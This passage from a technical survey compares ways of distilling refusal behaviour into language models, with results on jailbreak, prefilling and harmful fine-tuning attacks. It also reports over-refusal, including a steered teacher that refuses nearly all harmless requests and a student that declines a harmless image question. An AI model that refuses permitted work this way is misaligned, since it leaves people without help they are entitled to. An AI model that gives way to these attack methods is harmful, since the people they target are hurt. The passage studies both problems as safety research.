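|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion | Ordinary safety training | 0.55% | 18.74% | 51.29% |
| Llama, 3 billion | On-policy distillation with ULD | 1.05% | 23.58% | 49.12% |
| Llama, 3 billion | On-policy distillation with GOLD | 1.70% | 11.57% | 51.10% |
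| Llama, 8 billion | Ordinary safety training | 0.47% | 16.66% | 52.08% |
| Llama, 8 billion | On-policy distillation with GOLD | 0.44% | 11.86% | 54.51% |

Among the 3-billion-parameter students, the one trained with GOLD was the least safe before the mathematics training and the safest after it. ULD did worse than ordinary safety training, as one would expect, because its loss cannot distinguish a refusal from compliance. GOLD generally did better than ordinary safety training, but on JailbreakBench, one of the four sets, the 8-billion-parameter student trained with GOLD complied with 18% of requests, compared with 15% after ordinary safety training.

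The benefit of distillation was smaller in the Llama models than in SmolLM2. The final ASR was 64% lower with distillation than with ordinary safety training in SmolLM2, 38% lower in the smaller Llama and 29% lower in the larger one. The model family, tokenizer, size and loss changed together, so it is unclear which of these changes weakened the transfer.

In these experiments, SafeLM's safety passed to the student without reverse KL, since GOLD used Jensen–Shannon divergence and sorted differences. But the researchers trained no Llama student on SafeLM's text, so it is unclear whether student-written text was necessary. The experiments also don't test whether subliminal transfer needs a shared starting model, because the training prompts were directly about safety.

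The utility term also contributed to safety. When the researchers removed it from the smaller Llama's training, ASR rose by 13.49 percentage points during mathematics training instead of 9.87, and accuracy was 47.35% instead of 51.10%.

### Harmful fine-tuning and images

A model that still refuses harmful requests after training on mathematics problems may stop refusing if someone deliberately trains it to comply. To test this, Shang and colleagues replaced part of the GSM8K data with harmful questions and answers, keeping the total number of examples fixed. They then asked the SmolLM2 models 500 other harmful questions.

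With no harmful training data, the on-policy student complied 21.4% of the time and the model with ordinary safety training 38.4%. These rates are much higher than those in the first table because the questions and the judge were different. When 10% of the training data was harmful, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and at 20% and above the student no longer had an advantage. SafeLM itself complied only 23.2% of the time at 20% and 40.8% at 40%. So the student acquired some of its teacher's resistance to accidental damage, but little of its resistance to deliberate damage.

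In another experiment, SafeLM taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that can read images. SafeLM cannot read images, so it scored only the student's answers to text prompts. The student had already gone through safety training with images. After further training on science questions, its ASR on harmful image prompts rose from 0% to 8.8% with distillation and to 33.3% without it. The distilled student had also trained on general image instructions, which the other model apparently had not, so distillation may not explain the whole difference.

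### Students with a different architecture

These experiments succeeded across models because the loss uses only next-token probabilities. The student must be able to write text and assign probabilities to its tokens, and the teacher must be able to score the same text. Some other forms of distillation match the two networks' internal layers, so they need layers that correspond. On-policy distillation does not require this, although some student architectures may learn from the scores more easily than others.

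Most language models are transformers with full attention, which keep information about every earlier token and consult it at each step. The memory this needs grows with the length of the text. Linear-attention and state-space layers, such as Mamba, instead compress the text so far into a state of fixed size. In the simplest linear-attention layer, each token t adds to the state S:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\,\phi(k_t)^{\top}$$

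where v_t contains information from the token and φ(k_t) determines how later tokens can retrieve it. Hybrid models combine such layers with a few full-attention layers. A mistake in the student's text enters the compressed state and can affect every later prediction, which gives a further reason to train these students on their own text.

In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) converted two transformers into hybrids by replacing 27 of the 36 attention layers in each, and used the original models as teachers. They first trained the new layers to reproduce the outputs of the old ones, then distilled on fixed text, and finally on text the student generated. In this last stage, rollouts started at 512 tokens and doubled in length, up to about 32,000, whenever the divergence stopped falling.

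With one of the models, Qwen3-4B, they compared three sources of text for the last stage. After 400 million tokens, the results were:

| Training text | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-written | 87.0% | 33.3% | 31.7% |
| Teacher-written | 80.0% | 17.5% | 16.7% |
| Existing dataset | 78.1% | 17.1% | 15.8% |

Student-written text helps much more here than in Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, which fits the idea that it helps most for long responses and for students that cannot easily reproduce the teacher. But the on-policy runs used reverse KL, while the other two apparently used forward KL, so this difference may explain some of the advantage, as in the safety experiments.

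Raje and colleagues tested mathematics, common sense and the retrieval of facts from long texts, but not dispositions such as refusal. Their students kept all of the teacher's weights outside the attention layers, so a student that still refused might have retained that behaviour through the conversion. Showing that distillation restored it would require measuring refusal both before and after the last stage.

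Two of NVIDIA's hybrid models had teachers trained in safety-related behaviour. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes more than ten specialist teachers, one of which learned to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents and other tool outputs. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) includes a teacher for Nemotron 3.5 Super that learned from human preferences and was trained to abstain. The teachers in both cases started from versions of the student's own model, so neither pipeline tests transfer to a different architecture. No published experiment appears to have measured refusal, honesty or any other disposition before and after on-policy distillation from a full-attention teacher into a state-space, linear-attention or hybrid student.

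In its second stage, the Nemotron 3.5 pipeline uses a target that is a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student, which keeps training stable but could weaken such a transfer. If the student gives a compliant opening a probability of 0.25 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the mixture gives it 0.202, and the score shrinks from −3.22 to −0.21. However low the teacher's probability for a token, the score cannot fall below ln 0.8, or about −0.22.

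### Small teachers and larger students

SafeLM has less than a quarter as many parameters as the larger Llama. Transfer from a small teacher to a larger student is attractive because small models are cheaper to train, but a small teacher's probabilities also reflect its weaknesses. Shang and colleagues limited the damage with safety prompts and the utility term. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the training signal, using an idea similar to Δ-MOPD, which is described in the section on pipelines.

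Their method compares the small teacher with its own earlier version, from before reinforcement learning. Each token v that the larger student considers gets the reward

$$r(v) = \ln p_{\text{after}}(v) - \ln p_{\text{before}}(v)$$

Tokens that reinforcement learning made more likely get positive rewards. The justification comes from a standard result. If reinforcement learning maximizes a reward R minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, the best model is proportional to p_before × exp(R/β). Taking logarithms gives

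$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}} = \frac{R}{\beta} - \ln Z$$

where Z is the same for every response to a prompt. The difference between the two versions therefore ranks responses as the original reward did. The student trains on this signal with a penalty of strength α for moving away from its own starting point q₀, so its ideal result is

$$q \;\propto\; q_0\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

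Suppose safety training reduced a small model's harmful compliance from 30% to 3%, while a larger student already complies only 2% of the time. A student that copied the small model perfectly would comply 3% of the time and become less safe. With α = 1, the new method multiplies the student's probability of complying, 0.02, by 0.03/0.30 and its probability of not complying, 0.98, by 0.97/0.70. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the student complies about 0.15% of the time.

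Feng and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics. Their student R1-Distill-7B initially scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, above the 51.3% of its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, JustRL. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%, while copying the change that reinforcement learning had made in the teacher raised it to 63.1%. With the same teacher, Qwen3-4B rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. For one of the students, the transfer took about four hours on eight processors, not counting the teacher's reinforcement learning.

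The signal became less reliable in long responses, where the student may write text to which both versions of the small model assign low probability. The student averaged 48.8% on two competition tests after training on responses of up to 2,000 tokens, compared with 45.6% after training on responses of up to 6,000. Refusals are usually much shorter than 2,000 tokens.

This method requires an earlier version of the model without the safety data, but SafeLM has none because it learned safety throughout pretraining. SmolLM2 could take its place, since it has the same size and tokenizer, but the derivation would not strictly hold because reinforcement learning did not produce the differences between the two models. Comparing them would cancel out the weaknesses they share but not SafeLM's lower accuracy, so the student might learn to be less accurate as well as to refuse.

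## A prompted copy of the student as teacher

A chat model that would otherwise answer a harmful question may refuse if an instruction at the start of the conversation forbids such answers. But the instruction lengthens every prompt, and the model may stop refusing without it. Self-distillation with a prompted teacher trains the model to behave as if the instruction were always present. The teacher is a copy of the student that sees extra text, such as a safety instruction, a constitution (a written set of principles) or a worked solution, while the student sees only the user's request.

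If x is the request, c the extra text and y the student's response, the loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D\big(p(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t}),\;q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where p is the copy, q is the student and D is any divergence. Both start with the same weights, so without c the loss would be zero. At the start of training, every difference between the two therefore comes from the extra text.

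Bayes' rule gives another way to read the sampled-token score. If the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, the first score of token v after prefix s is

$$\ln\frac{p(v\mid c,s)}{p(v\mid s)}=\ln\frac{P(c\mid s,v)}{P(c\mid s)}$$

A token scores well if seeing it makes it more likely that the instruction was in the prompt. A refusal suggests a safety instruction, but a curt tone may too, and the loss encourages both.

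### One harmful request through a training step

Suppose someone asks how to read a colleague's private messages unnoticed. The student begins its reply with "Sure" 60% of the time, with "I" (the start of a refusal) 25% of the time, and with something else 15% of the time. This time it writes "Sure, start by" and goes on to help. The program then gives the copy a safety instruction, the request and the student's reply, and computes the copy's probability for each token:

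| Token | Student | Prompted copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 |
| , | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| start | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.92 |
| by | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

A full-vocabulary loss also raises the probability of "I". If the copy gives "I" a probability of 0.95 and everything else 0.03, the upward push on the logit of "I" is 0.70 under forward KL and 0.82 under reverse KL. After many such updates, the student starts more of its replies with "I", even though the instruction is never in its prompt. The copy can then score the rest of the refusal.

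These probabilities are invented, but Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported a similar pattern in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. On 500 replies to harmful requests, the predictions of a small Qwen model and its prompted copy differed most in the first 10 tokens and much less after the first 30. The difference was especially large at words such as "Sure" and "Here", and at formatting marks.

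### Choosing the instruction

Fu and colleagues' method, OPSA, gives the copy one of two instructions. For harmful requests, the copy must refuse briefly, without offering a safer version. For harmless requests, it must help without adding warnings. Each request in the training data must therefore be labeled harmful or harmless. The copy's weights stay fixed, and the loss averages forward and reverse KL.

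To choose the refusal instruction, the researchers had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidates. They measured each candidate's teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests for which adding the instruction turns an unsafe reply into a safe one. This requires no training. They then trained three models with a weak, a medium and a strong instruction:

| Model | Flip rate | Harmful requests answered after training | Harmless requests refused after training |
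|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11%, 71%, 78% | 73%, 11%, 5% | 0.3%, 25%, 24% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19%, 58%, 66% | 42%, 16%, 9% | 0%, 9%, 19% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 9%, 35%, 54% | 76%, 40%, 35% | 4%, 17%, 17% |

The harmful requests come from HarmBench and the harmless ones from WildBenign. In every model, a higher flip rate went with fewer harmful answers, and Fu and colleagues call the flip rate a reliable way to select instructions. But the three instructions ranked in the same order in all three models, so another property of the strongest instruction, such as its length, would have predicted the results equally well. Refusals of harmless requests also rose sharply between the weak and the strong instruction, although Fu and colleagues report no matching increase in over-refusal. The flip rate cannot detect such an increase because it counts only harmful requests, so even an instruction to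 refuse everything would get a high flip rate.

### SFT on the same model's refusals

OPSA's main baseline, ThinkSafe, also uses a prompted copy of the student. The copy writes refusals to the harmful requests, a classifier removes unsafe ones, and the student trains on the rest with SFT. The unprompted model writes the answers to harmless requests.

Fu and colleagues compared the two methods on five reasoning models. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, later repeated the comparison on three models with partly different tests. The table gives average rates, with Fu and colleagues' results in the first five rows:

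| Student | Harmful answered: SFT | Harmful answered: OPSA | Harmless refused: SFT | Harmless refused: OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0% | 15.4% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0% | 32.3% | 13.9% | 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (repeat) | 20.5% | 11.3% | 2.6% | 10.6% |
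| Qwen3-4B (repeat) | 7.0% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| R1-Distill-7B (repeat) | 29.6% | 6.6% | 4.2% | 12.6% |

Students trained with on-policy distillation gave fewer harmful answers in seven of the eight comparisons. The effect on harmless requests is less clear, since students trained with OPSA refused fewer of them in four comparisons and more in the other four, including all three of Liu and colleagues'. The first five students also scored 3.0 points higher on average in reasoning and programming with OPSA than with SFT, but in the repeat, two of the three models did slightly worse with OPSA.

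The direction of the divergence does not seem to explain the safety advantage. Fu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B on its own text with forward KL alone, the direction that SFT estimates. That student answered 11.8% of harmful requests and refused 10.3% of harmless ones, both lower rates than the SFT student's. However, OPSA also used the copy's full probabilities, while SFT used single tokens, and it had an extra instruction for harmless requests. Training a student to match the copy's full probabilities on the copy's own refusals would show how much the student-written text contributes.

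Prefilling attacks provide stronger evidence for training on student-written text. In these attacks, the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and the model has to continue it. Such openings appear in the student's rollouts but not in the copy's refusals. OPSA did better than SFT against prefilling in all five of Fu and colleagues' models. In R1-Distill-1.5B, the attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time after OPSA and 14.3% after SFT. Against attacks in which another model keeps rewriting the request, OPSA did worse than SFT in three of the five models. OPSA's advantage is most consistent against prefilling, where the compounding-error argument predicts one.

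### Starting from a written policy

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, start from a safety policy and no example requests at all. A strong language model reads the policy and invents requests that violate it. The program then selects the requests on which the policy most changes the student's behaviour. For each request, it generates a reply y_S without the policy and a reply y_T with it, and computes

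$$s(x)=\frac{\ln q(y_S\mid x)}{|y_S|}-\frac{\ln q(y_T\mid x)}{|y_T|}$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the reply. The score is high if the unprompted student finds the policy-guided reply much less likely than its own. In Qwen2.5-7B, selecting requests this way raised the share of attacks resisted on the WildJailbreak test from 74% to 88%, compared with choosing the same number at random. The score measures any change in wording, though, so a request can rank highly because the policy makes the reply more formal.

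The student trains with reverse KL for 50 steps. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Model | Harmful answered | Harmless answered | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.5% | 94.4% | 43.8% |
| Original, with the policy in its prompt | 19.3% | 85.2% | 44.9% |
| SFT on another model's safe responses | 8.0% | 81.6% | 38.0% |
| PolicyAlign | 7.0% | 88.8% | 44.6% |

The SFT responses came from a different model, so this is not a fair comparison of teacher-written and student-written text. More surprisingly, the student without the policy was safer than the original model with it (second row), and it also answered more harmless questions. The other two models that Wu and colleagues trained showed the same pattern.

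One reason may be that the teacher improves during training. Its weights move 1% of the way towards the student's at each step, so after 50 steps the original weights make up only about 61% of the mixture. (In Wang and colleagues' experiment, described in the section on forgetting, training collapsed when the teacher moved 5% per step.) Another reason may be that most of the invented training requests were direct, so the teacher could refuse them reliably. With the policy in its prompt, the original model answered under 0.4% of direct harmful requests but 33% of the disguised ones in WildJailbreak. The student may then have learned from the direct requests to refuse disguised ones that the prompted model answers.

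### A teacher that refuses nearly everything

*SafeSteer* makes its teacher by changing the activations of a copy of the student, without a special prompt. It averages the student's activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, takes a direction that separates the two, and adds it to the copy's activations at every token. This teacher refused 96.5–100% of 805 harmless instructions, such as a request for an easy way to clean a showerhead, but its students refused only 1.2–4.0%, compared with 1.4–2.2% before training.

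The training set-up helps explain this. It used 100 harmful requests and no harmless ones, so the loss never included the copy's refusals of harmless requests. The loss also covered only 50 tokens, chosen because the added direction made them more likely during refusals. One pass through the data took only 25 batches. The students also had little to learn, since they answered only about 3–5% of harmful requests before training. In Llama-3-8B, training lowered that share from 3.75% to 3.54%, so there was little opportunity for any disposition to transfer.

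Another possible explanation, which the paper does not test, is that refusals have different causes in the teacher and the student. The teacher has the added direction whatever the request, but the student doesn't, so it must produce the refusal from what it reads. Training can strengthen the link between refusal and the signs of harm the student already recognizes, and harmless requests show few of those signs. If this is right, adding harmless requests to the training set, with the same teacher, should make the student refuse them too.

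The paper does not establish which of these conditions is essential. The researchers trained a version with the loss over the whole vocabulary, but they compared only its mathematics and programming scores, not its refusals of harmless requests.

### After the reply has gone wrong

In the example at the start of this section, the prompted copy penalized "Sure" heavily but hardly penalized what followed. To measure how far this problem extends, Liu and colleagues had the student begin replies to harmful requests and the prompted copy continue them, then measured the share of complete replies that were safe. This share, the teacher rescue rate, fell steeply as the student's part grew longer. A refusal instruction therefore seems to be a weak defence once a harmful answer has begun.

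Long rollouts also have a benefit. When the copy wrote the beginning and the student continued, longer safe beginnings led to more safe endings. Liu and colleagues therefore let the length of rollouts grow during training. At each check, the program sets the limit to the longest of 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens at which the rescue rate is still at least 75%. In Qwen3-1.7B, the limit stayed at 128 until step 50 and then rose to 1,024. The trained student resisted 86.1% of harmful requests, compared with 82.8% with a fixed limit of 1,024 and 85.1% with a fixed limit of 512, so a well-chosen fixed limit gives most of the benefit.

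Liu and colleagues' second complaint is that training on differences in style drowns out the safety signal and harms reasoning. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between student and copy, but 71% of those tokens had no apparent connection with safety. These included punctuation, function words and places where both models ranked the same word first but gave it different probabilities, and together they accounted for about half of the divergence within the 8%.

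Their remedy is to filter pairs of words, one preferred by the student and one by the copy. Before training, a language model selects the pairs that mark a turn towards refusal or caution, such as "The" against "But", or "make" against "check". The loss then covers only the positions where such a pair occurs, about seven tokens per response. With both remedies, Qwen3-1.7B resisted 91.2% of harmful requests and averaged 61.7% on reasoning, compared with 83.5% and 60.5% with neither.

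Liu and colleagues also trained students on one category of token at a time, and found that even the discarded tokens made them resist more harmful requests. Before training, the model resisted 54.4% of these requests. Training only on function words raised this to 75.6%, and training only on places where both models preferred the same word raised it to 79.3%. Training on words that look irrelevant can evidently transfer a disposition, as Tang and Yen found for harm avoidance. The filter makes training more efficient and less harmful to other abilities, but a developer could not rely on a similar filter to prevent a student from learning an unwanted trait.

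### Safe answers that say less

In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a more serious side effect. They gave a safety constitution to a copy of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads text and images, and used that copy as the teacher, training the student with reverse KL. On one test of harmful image prompts, the share of safe replies rose from 68.6% to 99.5%. But on another safety test, judges found the student's answers more helpful than the original model's only 25% of the time. For example, the student said it could not help when asked about an image of circus elephants, whereas the original model had described how trainers treat them and condemned the cruelty.

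The constitution had made the teacher's replies brief and cautious, and reverse KL then concentrated the student on the most typical of them. Adding forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain brought helpfulness back to 46%, but left the student hardly safer than the original.

Wen and colleagues explain the loss of helpfulness with a simplified geometric model. A constitution marks a boundary to stay behind and gives no target to aim for. Let ρ be the correlation between the directions in which replies become more expressive and more compliant with the constitution's limits. In the model, pressure from the boundary changes expressiveness in proportion to

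$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho^2}$$

At ρ = −0.5 this is −0.67, so two units of pressure would reduce expressiveness by about 1.3 units. At ρ = 0, the pressure would not affect expressiveness. The formula describes the side effect but cannot show why the two directions conflict, because it assumes that they do.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the teacher before it trains the student. With the constitution in its prompt, the teacher trains on the original model's ordinary answers, which preserves their length and detail. It also trains on safe answers from stronger models, reworded by the original model. The new student's answers beat the original model's 78% of the time for safety and 81% for helpfulness. This works much better, but part of the improvement now comes from the stronger models.

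### What the student takes from the prompt

A student could learn the rules in the constitution or only the style of answering it produces. Wen and colleagues found that the student's answers shared almost no vocabulary with the constitution, so the student was not copying its wording. The short refusals suggest that much of what it learned was style. Length passes easily from teacher to student in other settings too. In the LMSYS experiment described in the section on the training loop, a student learned to reason more briefly without any reward, although its teacher was a retrained model rather than a prompted copy.

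High refusal rates on harmful requests don't show whether a student learned the policy or only became more wary in general, because either would produce them. A better test uses pairs of similar requests that the policy treats differently. PolicyAlign's students came closer to passing such a test. They still answered 88.8% to 90.4% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, but that was 2 to 6 percentage points lower than the original models' rates, so they had picked up some general wariness along with the policy.

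The distinction matters for honesty when the extra text is a worked solution. A copy given the solution has little uncertainty to express, so it gives low scores to phrases like "Wait" or "I'm not sure". The student learns to leave them out even though it wasn't given the solution. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of self-distillation made reasoning compressed and overconfident. In their own safety experiments, training with a copy that was given a reference answer made the student less safe and less helpful than the original model.

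### The limit set by the prompted model

The method can pass on only behaviour that the extra text brings out. *SafeSteer* gave four models a short instruction never to produce harmful content. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the share of harmful requests answered from 4.59% to only 4.46%, so a student of that prompted copy would have had almost nothing to learn about refusal. Fu and colleagues expect smaller gains when earlier training has overwritten a model's safety knowledge. A model that has only been pretrained may have no habit of refusal to bring out.

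The limit applies to what the prompted copy does on the student's text during training. The student can still outperform the prompted copy on other requests, as PolicyAlign's students did on disguised ones. Wen and colleagues also claim that their student broke the "teacher ceiling", but they showed only that it outperformed the teacher without its constitution, not the prompted teacher that had scored its answers.
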